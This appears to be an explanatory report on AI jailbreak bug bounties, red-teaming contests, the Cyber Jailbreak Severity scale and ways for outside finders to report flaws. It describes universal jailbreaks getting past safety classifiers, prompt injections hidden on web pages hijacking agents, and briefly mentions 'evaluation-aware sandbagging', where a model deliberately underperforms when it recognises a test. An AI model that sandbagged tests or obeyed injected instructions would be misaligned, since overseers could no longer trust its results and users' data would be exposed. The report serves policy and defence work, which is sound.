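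Anthropic has also made its safety commitments more dependent on what its competitors do. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

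Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. A careful developer that stops may leave the most advanced models to less careful developers and lose the chance to study those models' dangers. But any company can make this argument about its rivals, and a promise to stop that lapses when a rival keeps going doesn't restrain anyone in a close race.

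In the revision, Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, submitting some of them to outside reviewers, and setting out a roadmap of safety goals. Critics can use these to notice a decline in safety. But Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

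Customers also exert pressure. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. The September update addressed that complaint. A developer can reduce interruptions by training a more accurate classifier or, less safely, by shrinking the safety margin, and customers can't easily tell which it has done.

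This pressure is likely to grow. Around the time of Fable's launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could soon release similarly capable models with fewer protections, according to SC Media. It has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer, so that no company loses business by being careful. California's SB 53 is a small step toward this. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days, but it sets no minimum level of protection for revised frameworks.

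## Paying people to attack: bounties and contests

Amazon employed the researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Most people who can find such a flaw have no employer with a reason to report it, and some would rather publish or sell it. Developers therefore offer money for reports. These programs are modeled on software bug bounties but need stricter rules, because the proof that a jailbreak works may itself be dangerous, such as advice on nerve agents.

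### From invitation to payment

A bounty's scope defines what people may attack and what kinds of flaws earn money. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of safeguards that the company had not yet released. If participants find a flaw at that stage, the developer can fix it before release.

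The developer then decides whom to let in. About 800 people applied to Anthropic's programme, which HackerOne helped to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the results, reports that Anthropic invited 405 of them and about 183 actively participated. The company chose people for their experience, the time they could spare and their "demonstrated ethical judgment".

Participants then receive a list of test questions. Anthropic used ten about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions revealed nothing dangerous. A technique counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Without a fixed list, the finder and the developer could disagree about how wide a range of requests a technique must work on.

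Another language model usually grades the answers, using a written marking scheme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a later version of the safeguards with eight questions. A response passed if it earned at least half the score of a response from a model without safeguards. Someone who gets past the classifiers but draws only incoherent answers from the model therefore wins no prize.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single prompt, in a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Anyone who later found an equally good jailbreak could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. An NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and messages.

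### What Anthropic's hunters found

None of the 183 participants in the first programme got all ten answers with one technique. To estimate how many hours they had spent trying, the researchers paid them $50 for each completed survey and told them the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The surveys cost almost $3,000, so the estimate is based on fewer than 60 responses.

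The safeguards refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power. The bounty could not reveal these problems, since even a classifier that blocked everything would have withstood the attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, describes an improved version. This version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model alone, and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points.

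From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The safeguards held for five days. On the last two days of the contest, four entrants passed every level, and Anthropic judged one technique universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, although two of them had not qualified for either prize. The other entrants received nothing, so the payments averaged about $15 for each hour that all entrants spent attacking.

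The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, so Anthropic re-marked the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

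In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and had participants attack an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers. When it launched Claude Opus 4 later that month, participants moved to a new programme that tested the classifiers on that model. Anthropic (2025) also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that people had noticed on social media or forums.

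Participants in the bounty for Claude Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding one in February 2025 took about 3,700 hours of attack. If Fable 5's safeguards were no harder to beat, and discoveries came at random, there would be about a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (*e*<sup>−1000/3700</sup>). This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single discovery, and the Fable 5 participants may have been more skilled. But Quartz (2026) reports that American and British government testers and outside organisations also found no universal jailbreak after spending thousands of hours on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch.

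### What different flaws are worth

OpenAI has separate bounties for biology, other safety problems and ordinary security flaws. In July 2026 it turned the biology bounty into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement includes no findings, and a non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from describing any.

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty to the public in March 2026. The bounty mainly covers harm involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. For example, someone might show how a prompt injection hidden on a web page makes an agent leak its user's data. People can also report ways to evade account bans, but jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to Quinn.

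Bounties for ordinary security flaws are far higher. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced an increase in the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. According to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now normally earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses for loyalty and for a high-quality report. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers isolate the bug. The company also topped up bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the increase.

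| Programme | What earns money | Top reward | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks, several kinds of harm | $15,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, weapons | $25,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, biology | $35,000 | Invited applicants |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, biology | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
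| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Mainly harm involving agents | $7,500 | Anyone |
| Google's AI bounty, 2026 | Harmful actions and data leaks by AI products | $20,000 | Anyone |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Ordinary security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |

The figures for Google and for Anthropic's 2026 programme come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google also excludes jailbreaks. The programmes that pay for jailbreaks are closed and the open ones exclude them, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak of a hosted model has few ways to get paid for it. Anthropic has a public channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it does not pay for them.

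Security flaws may be expensive partly because brokers have competed to buy them for years. A developer can also be surer of what it is buying, because a patch usually removes a security flaw for good.

### Contests open to everyone

Unlike standing bounties, contests have a closing date and a fixed prize fund. OpenAI launched its $500,000 contest on 5 August 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each team could submit up to five flaws in the smaller model and had to explain how to reproduce each one, according to a copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*. There were ten prizes of $50,000 each.

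MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a machine-learning research centre in Munich, reports more than 5,900 participants. The prize money therefore averaged about $85 per participant. The centre's team reached the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. Another entrant won an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test (ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*).

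Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that the contest rewarded "novel" flaws. This made sense because the model's weights were published, so the findings could mainly help developers with their next models. Entrants could discuss their findings openly, and the judges included people from Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research as well as OpenAI.

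Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the leading developers, holds contests on a platform called the Arena. In October 2026 it launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants used prompt injections to try to take control of agents in simulated environments. A person had to supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

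In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, people jailbroke models from every developer. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that some Chinese open models were jailbroken within minutes, while the better-protected American ones usually lasted many hours but rarely much more than a day. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have become much more robust since then and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep them interested.

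The pay may not help. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan held with the AI Security Institute, the top ten contestants each won between about $2,600 and $9,300 in total. The winner broke the agents 924 times and received about $7,300, or about $8 per success.

### Report it, post it or sell it

Suppose somebody has found a universal jailbreak and is deciding what to do with it. The figures are invented. Posting it would bring followers and perhaps a job, which she values at $8,000. A criminal offers $40,000, but there is only a 50% chance that he will pay, and she puts the risk of prosecution at $10,000. Selling is therefore worth $10,000 to her on average.

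The value of reporting it is

*D* × [*p* × (*B* + *C*) + (1 − *p*) × *F*] − *W*

*B* is the bounty, *C* is the value of public credit, and *p* is the chance that the developer accepts the report. *F* is the value of posting the jailbreak if the developer refuses the report. *D* is the share of the value left after the wait for a decision, and *W* is the cost of writing the report. With *B* = $25,000, *C* = $5,000, *p* = 30%, *F* = $8,000, *D* = 0.9 and *W* = $1,000, reporting is worth $12,140, more than either alternative.

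| Terms of the bounty | Value of reporting | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $12,140 | Report |
| No public credit | $10,790 | Report |
| Long delay (*D* = 0.6) | $7,760 | Sell |
| NDA, so no credit and no posting after a refusal | $5,750 | Sell |
| NDA, bounty doubled to $50,000 | $12,500 | Report |
| NDA, bounty doubled, chance of acceptance halved | $5,750 | Sell |

A finder who would never deal with criminals chooses between reporting the jailbreak and posting it, which would bring her $8,000. She reports it in the same three cases and posts it in the others.

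The NDA reduces the value of reporting by $6,390, but only $1,350 of that is lost credit. The rest comes from losing the right to post the jailbreak if the developer rejects it. A developer could remove most of this deterrent by releasing people from the NDA when it rejects their reports. A developer that thinks a jailbreak is too minor to pay for should have little to fear from its publication.

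As the last row shows, a developer can double the reward and attract nobody new if its rules also become twice as hard to satisfy. Finders rarely know their chance of acceptance, so they have to guess, and they have reason to guess low if the developer keeps all its past decisions secret.

Even a finder who dislikes the developer, or has no scruples, may decide to report. Selling a jailbreak is difficult because the buyer wants proof that it works, and once he has seen the text he can copy it without paying. Someone else may also report the same technique, and the developer may then block it before the sale. If these problems cut the chance of payment from 50% to 30%, selling is worth only $2,000. A criminal who has to stay anonymous gains nothing from fame, so even the $5,750 under the NDA would then be his best offer.

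Someone who finds a jailbreak could sell it before reporting it for the bounty. A bounty can't prevent this, so the developer has to look for signs of earlier use. In May 2025 Anthropic listed its bounty as one of several defences, alongside rapid responses to newly discovered jailbreaks and outside firms that watch forums and black markets for them.

### Why developers insist on vetting and silence

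In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic said it made its programme invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. Another reason to restrict entry is the access participants get. In Gray Swan's private arenas, they sometimes attack models with no safeguards at all, and opening those arenas to the public would be reckless.

Some people may also join a bounty just to get access to the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* excluded users from its count of attempts if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their requests, because these users might have been using the programme for something other than red-teaming.

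Keeping a jailbreak secret can make it less dangerous while the developer works on a fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, scores jailbreaks on four factors, including how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest mark on this factor, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers private. They don't justify hiding how many reports a company received, how many it accepted or how long it took, because none of that would help an attacker. Vetting also has a drawback, which is that it keeps out people with no record of responsible work, including many of those most likely to sell a jailbreak. In terms of the model, their chance of acceptance is zero, so raising the price has no effect on them.

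They may turn to an independent buyer such as 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in many developers' models. After the Amazon finding became public, 0DIN said it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5. It has a business interest in advertising its collection, and a count of jailbreaks doesn't show how serious they are. Still, the figure suggests that finding no universal jailbreak is very different from finding no jailbreaks at all.

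### Where bounties go wrong

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and payments over the latest three months averaged $250, the minimum. The post lists the programme as starting in July 2025, months before the public launch, so OpenAI may have run it privately at first. The writer thinks the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI does not explain which reports it has accepted and rejected.

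The post also criticises OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement applies this requirement only to cases where outside text hijacks a user's agent, but the threshold is hard to defend even there. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing hidden instructions that work 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them.

A bounty's scope can also be limited to a single product. The GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI programming app, so someone who found a universal jailbreak of the same model in ChatGPT could not claim the reward. A company has good reason to start with one product, since the results are easier to check, but attackers will use whichever product is weakest.

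The developer also usually decides whether its own product has failed, and if it says yes, it has to pay out money and face some embarrassment. Anthropic was generous in February 2025, when it paid two people who had not met its conditions for a prize. However, nobody independent reviewed its decision that only one of the four techniques was universal. A panel like the one for the gpt-oss contest would make such decisions easier to trust, though its members would need to see material that developers prefer to keep private.

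An open bounty can also attract more reports than anyone can read. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had offered a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. During 2025 people increasingly used AI to write long reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He then tried shaming them in public, which helped a little (LWN).

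In January 2026 curl's bug bounty received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security vulnerability, according to ITPro (2026). *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the programme would close on 31 January.

Stenberg's next account, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), says that the project had returned to HackerOne in March and that worthless reports were no longer a problem. About 15 to 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, the same share as before the flood, and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who only wanted money. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trends, so better AI tools probably explain more of the change.

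Good reports also take time to handle. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time (quoted in Willison, 2026). At more than one report a day, curl's maintainers would have to confirm and fix about one vulnerability a week. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

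Bounties for universal jailbreaks are better protected against such floods because software can grade the answers to a fixed set of questions and discard failed attempts before a person sees them. OpenAI's safety bounty has no fixed questions, so its staff have to judge each report of possible harm.

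## Reporting a flaw: channels, severity scores and legal protection

Participants in a bounty programme can look up in its rules where to send a report, what counts as a flaw and whether they may talk about it. Someone outside any programme has to work this out alone. Suppose a researcher with no employer in the field finds a technique that gets several companies' models to help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons. She doesn't need a bounty payment, but she wants the companies to block the technique before a criminal finds it, and she would like to publish her findings afterwards.

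### Where to send the report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the leading developers' channels at the start of August 2026. What a finder could do depended mostly on the company and the subject:

| Developer | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | Biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open channel for Fable 5, unpaid, no NDA | Closed bounty with an NDA |
| OpenAI | No open channel | Closed bounty with an NDA |
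| Google | Feedback options in the product | Feedback options in the product |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | An email address |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | Excluded from its programme |

She can send Anthropic the cybersecurity half of her finding immediately. To report the biological half, she has to apply to the bounty program, wait for an answer and sign an agreement not to discuss the jailbreak. If Anthropic turns her down, she has no official way to report the more dangerous half.

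Good connections give testers only limited influence over how companies respond to a reported flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Sometimes the two had to approach employees they knew personally before anyone paid attention to a finding.

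Google says it doesn't want a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support their view, at least for known types of attack. Even if Google is right about the effort, it has reason to learn about problems early when they take a long time to fix.

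Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the alternatives Google offers. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content warns that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a method, so an employee who read the complaint would see one bad answer but not learn how to produce many more.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply from SpaceXAI's email address. He and Gleave suspect that such silence is sometimes deliberate. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI reasoned this way, and ignoring reports also carries legal risks. The woman who sued OpenAI over her alleged stalker bases her case partly on a warning she says the company ignored.

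In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 specialists. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which may deter people who fear losing their accounts if they report a flaw.

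In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for ordinary security flaws, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks. These did little for someone in her position because neither gives outsiders a new place to report a jailbreak. In December, a researcher who had reported weaknesses to Anthropic in July was still complaining of unanswered emails.

### How serious is the jailbreak?

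A company that receives her report has to decide how quickly to respond. It can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more of them. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two documents that help sort cybersecurity jailbreaks. One lists what Fable 5's classifiers should block. They should always block work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that honest professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's system with permission, until Anthropic can better recognise those professionals. A jailbreak that unlocks only low-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems,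 is a minor finding, because the classifiers block such tasks only as a safety margin.

The other document is the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same | Even experts work much faster |
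| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

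Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker has to know about language models. If the jailbroken model produces ten attacks and only an expert can identify the one that works, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. On a scale like this, adding points is roughly like multiplying the underlying dangers. If each point stood for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as dangerous, whichever axes the points came from.

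A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated informational without further calculation, however easy or well known it is. A zero on any other measure does not have this effect, so a narrow jailbreak can still score highly overall.

Anthropic can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but it can't lower it. It might raise the level if a narrow technique had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix were possible soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another. This rule makes sense because a company that grades its own product has more reason to argue for a lower score than a higher one.

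However, the minimum applies only to the current assessment, and the score can fall when circumstances change. In Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, the logging flaw, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 scores zero today. The model does the same thing in both cases, but other tools can now do it too. A CJS score therefore needs a date. If a company leaves a jailbreak open for a year, the jailbreak's score may fall even though the company has done nothing.

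Some of the draft's scoring choices could have awkward results. The draft counts other AI models among the tools an attacker already has, but leaves unclear whether this includes rival models that the same technique has jailbroken. If it does, the researcher's finding could score low for every model because the technique works on all of them. Keeping the technique confidential also lowers the score, because a confidential technique gets zero for discoverability. That fairly reflects the danger today, but if a company fixes the highest-scoring flaws first, her report will wait longer because she was discreet, and a finder in a hurry may notice that posting the jailbreak would raise its priority. A company could avoid this by also scoring each report on how bad things would be if the technique leaked.

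Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows how much a severity score can depend on capability gain. Even though the report led to the model's suspension, it might have been rated informational because weaker models could reproduce its demonstrations. But the researchers had tried the technique only on known and planted flaws, and a finder who stops once she has proved her point will often produce evidence for a low score.

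### What software scores got wrong

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns against using the new scale the way people used CVSS. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, although the scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is important. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that takes more context into account.

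Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, choosing repairs by EPSS can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. AI developers could make similar estimates more easily than software vendors, because a company that hosts its model can search its records for signs that someone is already using the reported technique.

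The CJS draft also doesn't account for where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a bank's computer systems. Resilient Cyber argues that scores should reflect what the model can reach and do, but that most organisations probably won't make the adjustment themselves, since few did so with CVSS.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a scale that partly fills this gap. Three of its four axes resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's multi-step task. The British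 AI Security Institute, for example, jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the technique to longer tasks.

Resilient Cyber is also concerned that outsiders will trust a scale less if the companies whose models it grades also write it. It would prefer the scale to come from a body with broader membership, such as the software-security group OWASP, which is developing a rival scale called AIVSS. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Its founders also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the two efforts could still merge.

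On 10 November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A scale from an industry body makes it less likely that every developer will invent its own, which Resilient Cyber considered the worst outcome. The question of ownership remains open because the Forum's members are the companies being graded.

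For an individual finder, the right to challenge a score may matter more than the formula used to calculate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. Outsiders could then see systematic undergrading even if every jailbreak stayed secret.

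### Can she be punished for looking?

The researcher has probably already broken the companies' rules, since most forbid users from seeking harmful answers. A company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. American laws on computer crime and copyright may also apply.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To qualify, people must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to the public and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

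For a jailbreak, this would mean testing through her own account, leaving other people's data alone, stopping once she has shown that it works and reporting it privately. The policy fits a biological jailbreak less well, because it concerns security flaws and lawyers could disagree about whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has one. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so a state can still prosecute and a company can still sue. A later administration can also withdraw the policy.

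The copyright problem comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the government considers exemptions, and it had already granted one for security research. Researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful output. The government refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and not from the ban.

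That refusal was a smaller setback than it sounds. If the Copyright Office was right, typing an unusual prompt into a chatbot often doesn't bypass an access control, so a tester needs no exemption. But she could still have her account closed or be sued over the terms of use, which were the more likely punishments.

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for both in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical one, it would also promise not to ban them. Since a developer can't easily tell a tester from a criminal by their prompts, it could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal to anyone it bans.

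A criminal might claim to be a researcher, as the Chinese espionage group did when it told Claude that it was testing security. A developer that stopped monitoring everyone who made this claim would lose one of its better defences. It can still flag and suspend suspicious accounts, provided it promises to review them fairly and restore those that belong to honest researchers. A suspended researcher would lose access for some days, but a spy would gain very little by posing as one.

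A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* set out a broader plan by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, which Longpre and Appel (2025) introduced in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper identifies three obstacles: the AI field has no culture of reporting flaws, too few places to report them and no legal protection for outside testers. It recommends standard report forms with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour, and a way to send reports to every affected company.

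If a developer's safe harbour covers only research within the scope of its security programme, and that scope excludes jailbreaks, someone who reports a jailbreak may have no protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think many researchers are in this position.

No company's promise of legal protection can cover every case. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime even for someone who only wants to report a problem, so a tester may break the law by collecting the evidence a report normally needs. Of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database had instructions for handling such cases.

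### One report, many companies

The researcher's technique works on several companies' models, so telling one company protects only some users. She could write to all of them, but the 12 reporting systems use forms with seven to 53 fields and classify harm in different ways. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

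The companies could themselves pass on the report. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement as voluntary, open only to members and limited to serious risks such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Lawyers had to help design it because competitors who exchange information can break antitrust law.

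By February 2026 the members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve honest or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. It did not publish how many jailbreaks its members had exchanged or how many fixes resulted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much the companies use the agreement.

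This arrangement can partly make up for a strict NDA, since the developer may share a finding that the finder can't. But a member must first accept her report, and she may never learn whether anyone passed it on. The arrangement alone also doesn't keep governments informed. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response need separate mechanisms, and that a combined one could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

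Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues built FLARE-AI so that people who find flaws can distribute their reports themselves. It is a free online form that first asks what kind of problem the user found, then shows only the relevant questions. Six answers are required, and the user can fill in up to 30 fields. Developers had told the designers that to reproduce a flaw, they need the model's name and version, and whether the user reached it through the website, an API or another company's product. For child abuse material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

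At the end, FLARE-AI suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should receive the report, and the user chooses among them. She can also download the report and send it herself. When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

One of FLARE-AI's connections is to CERT, the centre founded after the Morris worm. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI reports can enter VINCE, the system CERT uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. CERT's specialists review each report and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams follow. An unknown researcher can therefore reach vendors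 through an organisation whose emails they are used to answering, although CERT can't force an AI developer to fix anything.

Sharing the most dangerous findings widely is risky. Suppose she sends a jailbreak to 12 organisations, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 22% (1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>). For the biological half of her finding, she would do better to send a short description first and give the working technique only to those who need it to build a defence.

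Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. It would verify finders' identities and accept their reports all year. Specialists would grade each report against one standard, and the clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Participating developers would pay for the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

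CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. It proposes that CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department, work with the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when the public may be told. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also includes a clearinghouse, but more than three weeks later CNAS was still calling for a standing process for jailbreaks.

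A government clearinghouse would have helped in June, when officials had to judge Amazon's report in a hurry. It could compare models from every company and would not lose sales by calling a jailbreak serious. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and some finders will suspect that it would rather use a useful cybersecurity jailbreak than have it fixed. Researchers outside the United States may be especially reluctant to report to it. An independent body would have to build developers' trust from scratch, but finders would have fewer reasons to avoid it.

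### What she may publish, and when

The bounties for biological jailbreaks forbid participants from publishing anything without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this protects developers' reputations more than it protects the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also found commenters on the forum Hacker News who said the NDA had put them off OpenAI's biology bounty, though a few comments don't show how many capable testers stay away.

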